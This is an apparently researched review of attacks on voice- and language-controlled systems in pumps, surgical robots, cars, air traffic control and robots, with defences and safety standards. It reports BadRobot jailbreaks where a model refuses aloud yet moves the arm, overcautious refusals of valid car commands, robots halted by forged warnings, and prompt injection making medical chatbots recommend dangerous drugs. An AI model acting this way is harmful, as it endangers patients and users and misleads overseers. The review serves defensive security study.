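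Hou and colleagues also found that models that followed instructions better tended to be worse at resisting injected ones, while models with stronger safety training resisted them better. Both patterns are plausible, but they are based on only five models, so a single unusual model could produce either trend.

Phi-4-Multimodal ignored 94 percent of the plainly spoken questions, yet Chen and colleagues got it to misuse tools in 78 to 92 percent of trials that used computed changes to the audio. A manufacturer that tests a product only with people giving conflicting orders aloud could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

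### A language model inside the invented pump

The invented infusion pump turns speech into one of four commands. Adversarial audio could make its recogniser output the wrong command, but an attacker can do much the same with ultrasound. Neither attack can make the pump do anything outside those four commands.

Suppose the manufacturer replaced the recogniser with an audio-language model, so that nurses could speak more freely, and let the model set the rate through a software tool. Nobody has tested such a pump, so the risks described here are inferred. The model's input would include sound from the television, a visitor's phone and a relative on a video call, any of which might contain instructions. Since the pump has no internet connection, the model would have to be small enough to run on the device. Several of the models that Chen and colleagues attacked were built to run on local devices,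 and anyone can download them. Additional training by the manufacturer would change the model's parameters, but it is unclear how much this would weaken an attack computed on the public version.

The pump's dose limits and required button press would protect the patient as well as before if they stayed in separate software that the model couldn't change.

An attacker would probably find it easier to stop the model from acting on genuine commands than to forge one. On all three commercial agents, attacks were most reliable at making the agent refuse a request or respond that it could not hear the audio. A nurse who says "pause" and gets an apology can press the button instead, which takes a few seconds at the bedside and much longer from elsewhere.

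### Warnings and self-checks

The easiest defence is to warn the model about hidden instructions. Hou and colleagues instructed each model to follow the user's request and ignore any others in the recording. Salmonn's rate of resisting spoken questions rose from 48 to 75 percent and Qwen2-Audio's from 10 to 32 percent, but GPT-4o-audio-preview's rose only from 3 to 5 percent.

Warnings helped even less against computed changes. Chen and colleagues described the attack to Voxtral Mini and gave it examples, but the success rate fell by less than 7 percentage points for four of the six kinds of misbehaviour. Sadasivan and colleagues told Qwen2-Audio to ignore background noise, but their sound still made it produce "Hey Qwen" every time. AudioHijack works by drawing the model's attention away from the rest of the input, including any warning.

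A model can also check its own reply against the user's request. In the test by Chen and colleagues, this check caught 28 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 4 percent of normal replies. At that rate, a hospital that processed a thousand clean recordings a day would get about 40 false alarms daily. The check was better at detecting obviously malicious replies, but it almost never detected attacks that made the model refuse a request or claim that it heard nothing, because such replies look normal.

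### Looking for traces in the sound or the model

Other defences process the sound before the model receives it. Several simple ones stopped the Qwen2-Audio attack after it had travelled through the air. Raising or lowering the sampling rate by a fifth stopped it, as did noise reduction at full strength, but noise reduction at 75 percent strength had no effect.

Similar distortions did not reliably detect AudioHijack. Chen and colleagues distorted recordings and checked whether the model's output changed more for those altered by the attack than for clean ones. The method scored below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. They suspect that the distortions didn't remove the attack's computed echoes. Hiding parts of the recording from the model worked better, scoring 0.71 to 0.85, but still made too many errors for a security system.

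The most successful defense was monitoring the model's attention. AudioHijack has to draw that attention towards the audio, which leaves a pattern that a simple classifier can learn. The classifier detected 93 percent of attacks, and 98 percent of its alarms were correct.

Chen and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knows about the classifier, recomputing the changes so that they drew less attention. The attack's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points, while the share of attacks that the classifier caught fell from 93 to 69 percent. This was a mild adaptation, since they only relaxed one of the attack's requirements and did not train directly against the classifier. A more determined attacker might well do better, so 69 percent is probably optimistic. The detection method also needs access to the model's internals, which a device maker that rents a model over the internet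 doesn't have.

Detectors can miss attacks that were not designed to evade them. In 2016, Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier that caught 99.8 percent of distorted commands of the kind it had seen in training. It caught only 69 percent of commands of a kind it had not seen, which they had computed with knowledge of the Sphinx speech recognizer.

Liu, Li and colleagues developed a defence for overlapping speech that separates the voices in a recording and checks whether the instructions come from a consistent speaker. It doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice, and it detected attacks with up to 96 percent accuracy. But false alarms increased when many people were talking, which is a serious drawback on a hospital ward.

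The survey *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) notes that most current defences adapt methods designed for text or images. It recommends testing defences against attackers who adapt the sound, rather than against a fixed list of harmful prompts.

### Changing the numerical precision

One recent defence for speech recognisers was tested against such attackers. Computers can store the numbers in a model with more or fewer digits, and the choice normally makes little difference to the transcription. An adversarial change is more sensitive to this choice, because the attacker has fitted it to one pattern of rounding. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) therefore made the recogniser choose at random among three levels of precision each time it ran. For most of the recognisers they tested, this barely affected accuracy on ordinary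 speech.

Without the defence, the attacks almost always produced the exact text the attacker wanted. With it, they failed between 12 and 66 percent of the time on English speech, depending on the recogniser and the type of attack. The upper figure is close to the best this method can achieve, because a third of the runs use the same level of precision as the attacker, and in those runs the attack works as intended. Even in the best case, if the precision were chosen independently for each run, an attacker who played the sound three times would have about a 70 percent chance of getting the command through at least once.

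The same idea can serve as a detector. The recogniser transcribes each recording at all three levels, and large differences between the transcripts suggest an attack. The detector scored between 0.75 and 0.98 on the scale where 1 is perfect. It took 0.08 seconds per recording, compared with more than 7 seconds for an older method that adds random noise.

Pizarro and colleagues then computed changes that worked at all three levels of precision at once. All these adaptive attacks produced the exact text the attacker wanted, and the detector did no better than guessing. They note that existing defences share this weakness. The detection method also offers no mathematical guarantee, which would have to cover every change below a certain size, not just the attacks already tried.

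Adaptive attacks still evaded the detector when it was combined with another that measures how uncertain the recogniser is about its output. But to get past the strongest combination, the attacker had to make the noise much louder, which lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from between 17 and 19 decibels to between about 4 and −0.5. The defence then depends on a person hearing the noise and realising what it is, which is difficult on a ward full of fans, pumps and alarms.

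## Voice control in the operating theatre

Voice control reached surgery in the 1990s with a robot that could only move a camera. Newer research systems pull on tissue, bring up patient records or accept spoken corrections while they operate on animal organs. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* notes that most commercial surgical robots still have no autonomy, so the newer systems show what hospitals may use in the future rather than what they use now.

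### AESOP and its 23 words

In keyhole surgery, a surgeon works through small cuts and watches the instruments on a screen, so somebody has to hold the camera. AESOP, a robotic arm from Computer Motion, took over that job. According to *The history of robotic surgery and its evolution*, the first model was approved in 1994 and was controlled with pedals. The voice-controlled AESOP 2000 came two years later.

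A patent for the voice control, *Speech interface for an automated endoscopic system*, describes software that matched the surgeon's words against a stored list and moved the arm only if they formed a permitted sequence. Each command began with the robot's name, as in "AESOP move left". The surgeon could also change the speed, or save a camera position and return to it. Only "stop" worked without the name, which is sensible because stopping a camera by mistake usually does little harm.

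The patent also suggests a headset microphone, which picks up less background noise and makes accidental commands less likely. The robot could repeat a command aloud or show it on the screen, but didn't wait for the surgeon to approve it. A button on the pedal could turn voice control off.

*Voice vs foot pedal interfaces for control of the AESOP robot* (Allaf, Jackman and colleagues, 1998) compared the two ways of controlling the AESOP 2000 in a training box. Each user recorded 23 words six times, and the robot used these recordings to recognise that person's commands. Five surgeons then steered the camera around four targets. On the first day, a round took 97 seconds by voice and 43 by pedal. Voice control was more precise, with 1.4 overshoots per round compared with 3.2 by pedal, but the robot missed or misheard 4.8 commands per round. That figure includes both commands the robot ignored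 and commands it mistook for others, but only the second kind of error can send the camera the wrong way.

Voice control didn't save time in operations on patients either. Kraft, Jäger and colleagues (2004) ran a randomised study of gallbladder and hernia operations, with two groups of 120 patients, and found that preparation and surgery took significantly longer with the voice-controlled AESOP 3000. A review of camera controls, *User interfaces for actuated scope maneuvering in surgical systems*, lists background noise and the delay from repeating commands as drawbacks of voice control.

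### Seven commands that move an instrument

*Voice control interface for surgical robot assistants* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2024) describes a voice-controlled robot arm that handles tissue. The surgeon activates it by saying "hey robot". "Tense" makes the arm reach out, grasp the tissue and pull. "Pull more" and "pull less" adjust the tension, and "release" opens the gripper. "Stop" halts all movement, and "terminate" returns the robot to standby.

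OpenAI's Whisper transcribes whatever the surgeon says. The software then calculates the word error rate between the transcript and each of the seven commands, and picks the command with the lowest rate if that rate is below a threshold. Before moving the instrument, the controller checks that the action is achievable. It also makes the instrument pivot around a fixed point, which in a patient would be the cut in the skin.

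Matching whole words works poorly for such short commands. If Whisper writes "pull moor", one of the two words is wrong whether the surgeon said "pull more" or "pull less", so the error rate is 50 percent for both. A threshold above 50 percent would produce a tie between these opposite commands, while a lower one would require an exact transcript. "Stop" is a single word, so if Whisper writes "stopped", the error rate is 100 percent and the robot would probably keep moving.

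Davila and colleagues tested a voice-controlled arm with two non-native English speakers, who said each command 30 times. The team reports high accuracy for most commands, but two speakers are too few to draw firm conclusions about surgeons in general. The team also demonstrated the system on dummy tissue. The arm took an average of 1.7 seconds to respond, or 1.29 seconds for "stop". An arm that pulls for another 1.29 seconds after the surgeon says "stop" could injure a patient, depending on its speed and force, so voice shouldn't be the only way to stop it.

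### Free speech for scans and records

*Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control* (Park, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes VISA, a system that lets surgeons phrase requests however they like. VISA can show or hide patient information, CT scans and 3D models of the anatomy on top of the surgical video, but it cannot do anything else, including move an instrument.

VISA listens for the wake word "davinci" and transcribes the command with Whisper. A language model, Google's Gemma 3, corrects likely mistakes, rejects requests that VISA can't handle and chooses the action. The correction matters because Whisper often transcribed "CT" as "city".

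The wake word failed in 34 of 300 attempts, or 11.3 percent. Park and colleagues then tested 240 commands and measured success in three ways. When every stage had to be correct, including the transcript, VISA succeeded 65.8 percent of the time. Allowing the language model to repair earlier mistakes raised this to 89.2 percent, and letting the user try again raised it to 95.8 percent. Requests for two actions at once, such as zooming in and rotating a model, were harder.

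To check for false activations, researchers testing VISA left its wake-word detector on for an hour and spoke 15 unsupported requests, such as "Apply suction". None activated it, but this was a small test for a room where people talk all day. When the same requests followed the wake word, VISA wrongly accepted three, including a question about whether the patient's vital signs were stable. It had no data on vital signs, so it showed the previous information or hid the display. A surgeon could mistake the old information for an answer, even though no instrument had moved.

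### SRT-H and spoken corrections

SRT-H (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system from Johns Hopkins University and its partners, uses language to control surgical instruments. It has two models. The planner generates a short English instruction from camera images, and the other model converts that instruction into movements of a da Vinci, a surgical robot that a surgeon normally steers by hand.

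The planner writes both a task, such as "grab gallbladder", and a correction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and chooses which one to send to the movement model. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a detailed account of the work, explains that the planner does this every three seconds, using the five latest images. The movement model then generates about two seconds of motion. Because the planner's instructions are in plain English, a person can supply a correction too.

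The team trained SRT-H on about 18,000 demonstrations with pig gallbladders, some of which began with deliberate mistakes to teach the robot to recover. The robot then operated on eight gallbladders it had not seen before, none of them in a living animal. The 17-step task was to place clips on an artery and a bile duct and cut between them. The robot completed every step on all eight, with people helping only to load clips and change tools. It was nearly 41 percent slower than an expert surgeon. Eight successes are encouraging, but a robot that failed in three operations out of ten would still complete eight in a row about 6 percent of the time.

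Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* reports that the surgical robot SRT-H could respond to the team's spoken commands during the procedure. But nobody intervened in the eight scored operations, so the 100 percent success rate doesn't measure how well the robot follows speech. The results on the *SRT-H* project page cover success, duration and the robot's self-corrections, but not speech errors.

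The planner chose the right next step 97 percent of the time, but it chose the right correction from 18 kinds of movement only 70 percent of the time. Wrong corrections evidently didn't ruin the operations, perhaps because the planner checked again three seconds later. A single forged correction might be just as easy to recover from, but an attacker could repeat it.

The main safeguard was human supervision. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, said in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that a surgeon can always stop the robot and take over, and that the team ran it slowly to give the surgeon time to do so.

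Spoken corrections can also have lasting effects. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that follow a spoken correction immediately and later train on it. Two of its authors also worked on SRT-H, whose developers write on the project page that they hope human interventions will help the system improve over time. If a surgical robot learned this way, a forged correction could affect later operations unless someone checked the recordings before training.

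### Closed vocabulary or free speech

A closed vocabulary limits an attacker to a fixed list of commands, but some of those commands may be dangerous. Davila and colleagues' robot has only seven commands, and one of them makes it pull harder on tissue. VISA accepts almost any sentence but can only change what is on the screen. What a system can do therefore matters more than how many words it understands. The table gives plausible consequences of an attack on each system, inferred from its design.

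| System | A forged command could | A lost command could |
|---|---|---|
| AESOP | Move the camera away at a bad moment | Leave the camera moving after "stop" |
| The 2024 interface | Pull harder on tissue or let go of it | Leave the arm pulling after "stop" |
| VISA | Hide a scan or show the wrong part of it | Make the surgeon ask again or look elsewhere |
| SRT-H | Send a gripper in the wrong direction | Leave a mistake uncorrected |

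Accepting free-form commands introduces a weakness, because a language model that repairs garbled commands for surgeons will also repair them for attackers. Producing an exact phrase through a loudspeaker is difficult, but an attacker who wants VISA to display a CT scan may need only something close to "show the city", which a strict word list would reject.

SRT-H falls between the two. It learned from a limited set of instructions, but its movement model processes them with a general language model, which can turn any sentence into numbers. Unless separate software rejects unfamiliar sentences, how the robot responds to them depends on how the model generalises, and this is harder to test than a list of seven commands.

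Surgeons gain a good deal from being able to phrase requests freely. An AESOP user had to record 138 voice samples and remember the right words, while a VISA user can ask "How old is the patient?" or say "move front, front, front" to move through a scan. But Park and colleagues tested VISA on recorded video from one patient, which shows that the system can interpret requests but not that it improves surgery. For now, a reasonable compromise would be to let surgeons speak freely when asking for information and to require a short list of commands for anything that moves an instrument.

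### Push-to-talk, confirmation and motion limits

With push-to-talk, the microphone works only while the user holds down a switch. If a surgeon gave 30 two-second commands an hour, the microphone would be on for one minute of that hour, and ultrasound or a laser aimed at it would have no effect during the other 59. The closest feature in these four systems is the button on AESOP's pedal that turned voice control off.

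An attacker could still play a sound continuously and wait for the surgeon to press the switch. The sound would then overlap with the surgeon's voice, which makes the attack harder but not impossible, as Liu, Li and colleagues found with instructions played over a user's speech. Push-to-talk also ties up a foot or a hand, which voice control was supposed to free. "Stop" should work without the switch, just as it worked on AESOP without the robot's name. Attackers could then forge it, which is more dangerous when the arm is holding a bleeding vessel closed than when it is holding a camera.

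Spoken confirmation gives the surgeon a chance to catch recognition errors, but it does little against forged commands, as with the invented pump. At 1.7 seconds per command, confirming each one would also double the robot's response time to about 3.4 seconds, not counting the time to speak, and by then SRT-H would already have issued another instruction. Confirmation makes more sense for rare steps that are hard to undo, such as cutting a duct, and a pedal would be safer than a second spoken word.

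Limits on a robot's motion work regardless of who gave the command. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a robot without voice control removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward position, and a limit on its joints stopped it before the learned model could act. The robot was also set to stop if its instruments strayed more than 5 millimetres from the point where they entered the body, but they never strayed more than 0.84 millimetres. These limits would stop many wild movements, but they would not stop a small, smooth cut in the wrong place.

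### What a test of adversarial audio would need

None of the surgical studies described here tested adversarial audio. The closest experiment, in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), changed the robot's video instead. It targeted three learned control models on a da Vinci research robot, which picked up pieces of foam and sutured artificial tissue. The attacker knew the models' parameters and could alter the camera images as they crossed the network.

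Without an attack, each of the three models succeeded in seven to nine of ten foam trials. Random noise reduced each model's successes by at most one. When the attacker computed a new change for each image, all three failed every time. Computing each change took up to 4.6 seconds, but a small network trained in advance disrupted the robot just as completely in less than 8 milliseconds. Its changes were more visible, though they resembled changes in lighting. Across both tasks and 620 physical trials, the attacks reduced success rates by 61 percent on average. Jin and colleagues describe the study, which used no patients or animals, as the first of its kind.

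A similar test for voice control would have to play the adversarial sounds aloud in an operating theatre, using the surgeon's microphone and realistic noise from suction, alarms and conversation. It should cover the whole system, from the wake word to the arm's movement, because a wrong transcript matters only if the safeguards fail to stop it. It should also include ultrasound and lasers, which can deliver an ordinary command to the microphone.

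Testers would need to try both forging commands and suppressing them, especially "stop". They would also need to compare the results with those from random noise of equal loudness and with ordinary recognition errors. Both Davila and colleagues' interface and VISA use Whisper, whose parameters are public, so the test should assume an attacker who knows the model and can adapt to its defences. With a short command list, the transcription errors such an attacker causes would more often make the robot ignore a command than carry out a wrong one.

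Testers should measure an attack's success by its physical effect, such as how far the instrument moved or how hard it pulled on artificial tissue, rather than just by a wrong transcript. Surgeons and nurses should be present so that the testers can measure whether anyone notices and how quickly they stop the robot. If about 300 independent attempts all fail, testers can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the particular attack works less than 1 percent of the time under those conditions, but they can't rule out a better attack.

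## Voice control in cars, air traffic control and robots

Unlike the surgical systems, voice assistants in cars are already in public use. On the night of 25 February 2026, a driver on a Chinese motorway told a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric car, to turn off its reading lights. The assistant turned off the headlights instead, and the car hit a barrier. Ismail (2026), in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, reports that the manufacturer confirmed the incident and quickly issued a software update. According to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving*, while the car is moving, drivers can now turn off the headlights only by hand.

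The aftermath is relevant to attacks, although nobody had attacked the car. Owners of other electric cars tried similar commands. Ismail reports that most cars blocked an explicit order to turn off the headlights, but some obeyed vaguer orders about all the lights. Those cars apparently checked the wording of a command rather than its effect, so an attacker would need only a vaguer sentence to get past the check. The Lynk & Co update is stronger because it blocks the action however the command is phrased.

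### What a voice can reach in a car

Most spoken commands in cars concern comfort and navigation. Tesla's *Voice Commands* lists the climate controls, windscreen wipers, navigation, phone calls and apps. The driver presses a button on the steering wheel to give a command, a form of push-to-talk, and some commands work only when the car is in Park. Assistants in other cars also open windows. Spoken commands have traditionally not controlled braking or steering, because separate controllers handle those functions and no spoken command maps to them.

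Driver assistance is eroding that separation. In December 2025, Tesla began letting drivers set and edit routes by talking to Grok, a language model. Tesla North's *Tesla’s New Grok Feature Lets You Drive by Voice* (2025) notes that Full Self-Driving, the company's supervised driving software, can then drive the route. A forged command could therefore change where the car goes, although the driving software would still decide when to brake and steer. Tesla Oracle's *Grok to issue voice commands to FSD* describes the two systems as independent, but reports that Elon Musk promised to let drivers command Full Self-Driving through Grok within about three months. It warns that Musk's timelines are usually too optimistic.

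The Chinese manufacturer Li Auto has gone further with a driving model that carries out commands such as "pull over", "move forward 50 meters" and "speed up", as 42HOW's *LI Auto i8 Launches* describes. The model was released in August 2025, according to 42HOW's *How Is LI Auto Revolutionizing EV Safety with VLA and AES?* (2025). Gasgoo's *Li Auto unveils next-gen autonomous driving architecture MindVLA* lists "take the left lane" as a command for a related system. Li Auto's August model also judges the road and avoids obstacles, so it would presumably refuse a lane change that would cause a collision. A safety test would need to measure how reliably it refuses such commands.

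### Attacks on vehicle assistants

The published attacks on real cars are modest. DolphinAttack reached the navigation system of an Audi, but only from 10 centimetres. Sugawara and colleagues studied attacks through a voice assistant linked to the owner's car account, where the vulnerable microphone may be in the owner's living room. They used third-party software to connect a Tesla Model S to an assistant and could operate several functions by voice, with no PIN and no key nearby. Ford required a PIN to unlock the doors and start the engine remotely, but did not limit the number of guesses.

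*Robust Sensor Fusion Algorithms Against Voice Command Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes, but does not demonstrate, an attack in which one car follows another and sends ultrasonic commands to its driver assistance system. The attack looks difficult, given the short range of the attack on the Audi and the finding by Roy and colleagues that closed windows stopped their ultrasound. *Trustworthy Sensor Fusion against Inaudible Command Attacks in Advanced Driver-Assistance System* (2023) proposes combining the voice input with data from other sensors to detect such commands. This could catch "speed up" at a red light, but probably not a plausible command to take the next exit.

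Sound from inside the cabin seems a more likely threat than sound from outside. A passenger's phone can play a video containing altered audio, which closed windows won't block. Cars can subtract what their own loudspeakers are playing from the microphone signal, which should weaken an attack through the car radio, but they can't do this for sound from the phone's speaker. There appears to be no published test of computed adversarial audio against a production car's driving functions.

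*From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the next step, in which a language model decides whether to act on a command. Each of its 202 scenarios includes a command, a speaker, the state of the vehicle and a list of available functions. The vehicle's state matters because unlocking the doors, for example, may be fine in a car park and dangerous at motorway speed. The model must choose among seven responses: carry out the command, refuse, ask for clarification, ask for confirmation, leave the driver to do it by hand, respond to an emergency, or do nothing because the car lacks the function.

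In the 161 scenarios that did not call for immediate action, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash each wrongly approved it twice, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview three times, and Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run locally, 22 times. The even smaller Llama 3.2 3B made this mistake only six times, but it also refused 17 of the 41 commands it should have carried out. It refused all 41 when the researchers replaced their detailed rules with general safety advice. The three larger models were less reliable at leaving an action to the driver, choosing this correctly in 65 to 85 percent of the cases that called for it.

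Even two or three errors in 161 could be a problem, because an attacker can choose the scenario. The researchers set the models to always give their most likely answer, so a model that fails a scenario once will probably fail it again.

The benchmark also assumes that the car has transcribed the words correctly and knows who spoke them, but an audio attack can falsify both. A command forged in the driver's cloned voice would reach the model with an accurate transcript and the driver's name attached. Afroze and colleagues conclude that separate software must check permissions and the vehicle's state before any function runs. Such software would also help against forged speech, provided it relies on measurements like speed and not on the speaker's supposed identity.

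### Speech recognition in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers give instructions by radio, and pilots repeat them in a "readback" so that the controller can catch mistakes. A speech recogniser can transcribe the exchange, enter the instruction on the controller's display and raise an alert if the readback differs. *A Virtual Simulation-Pilot Agent for Training of Air Traffic Controllers* (2023) describes another use, in which software plays the pilot during training. It cites research on reducing controllers' workload, guiding aircraft on the apron (the parking area) and matching spoken callsigns to surveillance data.

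A speech recognition error in air traffic control differs from a forged command in a car because the recogniser only transcribes a conversation between people. The pilot acts on the controller's voice, so a wrong altitude in the transcript does not move the aircraft. Harm usually requires something else to go wrong too. For example, a pilot might read back the wrong altitude and the controller might miss it, while an adversarial sound prevents the software from raising an alert. A wrong altitude on the display could also cause errors in other software that uses it to predict conflicts between aircraft. A single false alert is less dangerous, but too many would lead controllers to ignore real ones.

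Ordinary aviation voice radio has no encryption or authentication, so an attacker who can transmit on the controller's frequency can pretend to be the controller and speak to the pilot directly. This is simpler than fooling the speech recogniser, which would require a sound that still works after passing through the radio's narrow range of frequencies. Everyone on the channel would also hear that sound.

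The attacker might still prefer to target the recogniser if the aim is to hide a mistake rather than cause one. Surveillance data then offers limited protection. The software can use it to reject callsigns that match no aircraft in the area, but a wrong callsign that passes this check will belong to a real aircraft nearby, which makes the error more believable.

There appears to be no published adversarial test of a speech recogniser for air traffic control. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022), a survey, gives healthcare, banking and military operations as its examples of critical uses. Attacks on general speech recognisers suggest that those used in aviation are vulnerable too, but they don't show how often an attack would make a controller miss a wrong readback. Measuring that would require a test with controllers at their desks and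 sound that has passed through a real radio.

### Robots that take spoken orders

There is more experimental evidence on robots. *BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct physical test among the work on spoken commands that Li and colleagues review. It used two commercial robot arms, a UR3e and a myCobot 280. A speech recogniser transcribed the user's speech. The language model GPT-4-turbo then wrote a reply to be spoken aloud and chose movements from a fixed list, and a camera helped the arm find objects.

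The attackers spoke openly and clearly, as any user would, and didn't need to know which model the robot used. One of their three techniques gave the model a role in which harmful behaviour was expected. Another rephrased a harmful request as an innocent-sounding movement.

The third technique exploited a mismatch between the model's words and actions. The model sometimes refused a movement aloud but still sent the arm the command for it. The researchers suggest that safety training focuses more on ordinary language than on outputs that resemble code. A tester who checks only the robot's spoken replies would record these cases as refusals.

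The team tried five requests from each of seven categories, including physical harm, sabotage and invasion of privacy. The arms carried out 68.6 percent of the harmful requests made with these techniques and 22.9 percent (8 of 35) of those made plainly. The sample is small and the model is old. In a larger digital test, the role-playing technique succeeded 83 percent of the time on GPT-4-turbo but 45 percent on the newer GPT-4o. Even so, the result for plain requests is worrying, because it suggests an attacker would need little special skill.

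An obvious defence is to compare the spoken reply with the planned movement. On another model, Llava-1.5, this reduced the mismatch technique's success rate from 36 to 21 percent. It had little effect on rephrased requests, whose success rate fell from 60 to 58 percent, because the model agrees to those in words as well as in actions.

An attacker can also exploit a robot's caution. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) describes a simulated home robot that received a picture of a room, a task and a transcript of nearby speech. The researchers added ordinary warnings to the transcript, such as an order to stop or a report of an overheating motor. The warnings were text, so the experiment involved no sound and no physical robot.

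With the most effective phrases, a single warning stopped the four tested models in 38 to 74 percent of trials. Three different warnings raised this to between 79 and 98 percent. On three of the four models, repeating the same warning three times worked less well than saying it once. Different warnings probably worked better because the models treated them as independent evidence of an emergency, although they all came from one attacker. Warnings that the models could check by camera, such as a spill on the floor, were less effective than a claim about the motor's temperature.

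Seven sets of instructions failed to solve the problem. Telling the models to distrust all audio reduced the average rate of stopping from 68 to 12 percent but also made them ignore nearly all genuine spoken warnings. Qwen3-VL stopped less often but spent its turns acknowledging the warnings instead of working. The spoken "stop" in surgery poses the same dilemma. Steinberg and Gal recommend handling such decisions outside the language model, for example with hardware interlocks or a voice check before the transcript reaches it.

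Spoken words can lead to an ordinary computer break-in. At a security conference in Hamburg, researchers showed that targeted sentences could make the Unitree G1 humanoid robot run system commands with full administrator rights. heise online's *39C3* explains that the robot used ChatGPT to interpret voice commands, and that this access would let an attacker watch through the camera in its head. Misleading sounds and network intrusions are therefore less distinct than the safety standards suggest.

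### Which standards cover a hostile sound

Suppose a sound from a passenger's phone makes a car turn off its headlights at night, even though no component has failed and nobody has broken into a network. The main standards and rules divide such cases by cause, so which ones apply can depend on whether somebody made the sound on purpose.

| Document | What it addresses | Sound that confuses the system by chance | Sound made by an attacker |
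|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in vehicle electronics | Only if it reveals a fault | Not analysed as a cause |
| ISO 21448 | Limits of a system that has no fault | Covered | Excluded |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks on vehicles | Outside its subject | Covered if the manufacturer identifies the threat |
| UN Regulation 155 | Attacks on vehicles | Outside its subject | Covered, probably as interference with a sensor |
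| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI components in vehicles | Covered | Not named in its scope |
| EASA's guidance | Machine learning in aviation | Covered | Covered as a security risk |

ISO 26262 is the main standard for functional safety in cars. Engineers list possible hazards, such as losing the headlights on a dark road, and rate each one by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. These ratings give the hazard a level from A to D, which determines how strict the development must be.

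The analysis covers malfunctions, so it would not lead anyone to test adversarial audio. It could still help, for example by producing a requirement that headlights stay on in a moving car at night, enforced by an independent check. That check would block a command to turn them off, whether the command was forged or misheard. The standard's second part also requires safety and cybersecurity teams to communicate, and an annex gives guidance on how.

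ISO 21448 fits the Lynk & Co crash much better. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns the risk of harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. Clause 7 has engineers look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that expose such a weakness. A driver's vague wording or speech on the radio could be one. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers, but it excludes cybersecurity threats, and so excludes a sound that an attacker computed to exploit the weakness. Testing by driving many kilometres would be unlikely to find that sound, for the same reason that testing with hours of ward noise would be.

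ISO/SAE 21434 deals with attackers, and its clause 15 sets out a threat analysis. The manufacturer identifies what needs protection, how someone could compromise it, how bad the result would be and how feasible the attack is. The method doesn't require the attacker to use a network, so it covers attacks by sound, but the manufacturer has to think of them. One permitted way of rating feasibility sorts attacks into network, adjacent, local and physical, and it isn't obvious which category fits sound from a video playing on the back seat. A team could also reasonably rate such an attack as infeasible on the existing evidence and decide not to test for it.

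UN Regulation 155 is the only vehicle document in the table that is law. It applies in the European Union, Japan and some other places, but not in the United States. Where it applies, manufacturers must meet it to get a new type of vehicle approved. Paragraph 7.3.3 requires an exhaustive risk assessment that covers the threats listed in Annex 5 and any other relevant risk. Item 16.3 on that list is interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. A microphone is a sensor in the ordinary sense of the word, so this is the closest any of the vehicle rules comes to mentioning the attack. Paragraph 7.3.6 requires enough testing to show that the security measures work.

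The regulation still leaves much to the manufacturer and the approval authority. It doesn't mention adversarial audio, prescribe a test or set a maximum success rate for attacks. If the risk assessment treats the assistant as a convenience feature, the microphone may receive little attention. That omission was easier to defend when assistants only changed the radio station than it is for a car that obeys the command "speed up".

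ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the two safety standards to AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Manufacturers that follow it define safety requirements for an AI component, show that the training and test data are suitable, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A manufacturer could use it to require that a speech recogniser withstand computed changes of a given size. But its scope covers errors and inadequate outputs and does not mention attackers, so a manufacturer could also follow it without setting such a requirement.

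In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, which would include a readback checker. Under its information security objectives (IS-01 to IS-03), the applicant should identify threats specific to machine learning that could affect safety, describe how to reduce them and verify that the measures work. An adversarial sound fits this description better than it fits anything in the vehicle standards. However, the document is guidance and leaves the choice of attacks to the applicant.

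Steinberg and Gal note that ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066, which cover industrial robots and those that work alongside people, do not address attacks on a language model's reasoning. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity where it affects safety, but false warnings would still be hard to cover. Stopping is normally the safe response for an industrial arm, so a safety analysis may not count a forged "stop" as a hazard. However, one task in the simulation was to bring a walking frame to a resident, and a robot that stops halfway leaves that person without it.

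## Language models that advise on medicines or renew prescriptions

A language model that controls no machine can still harm a patient by recommending the wrong medicine or renewing a prescription that a doctor would have stopped. The systems described here mostly take typed text, so an attacker can manipulate them with written instructions alone. If they also accepted speech, an attacker could hide instructions in audio.

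### Prompt injection in medical advice

In late 2025, a Korean team led by Suh Jun-gyo, a urology professor, tested this kind of attack in a study for the journal JAMA Network Open. They simulated conversations in which commercial language models gave medical advice, and added instructions meant to make that advice dangerous. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbot vulnerability produces unsafe medical recommendations, Korean research team finds* (2026) reports that the models gave unsafe responses in more than 94 percent of the tested interactions.

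The models did barely better when the possible harm was extreme. Scimex's *AI chatbot health advice is vulnerable to deliberately malicious prompts* reports that malicious prompts succeeded 91.7 percent of the time in those cases, which included recommending thalidomide, a drug that can cause severe birth defects, to pregnant women. Other cases involved medicines that are risky in combination.

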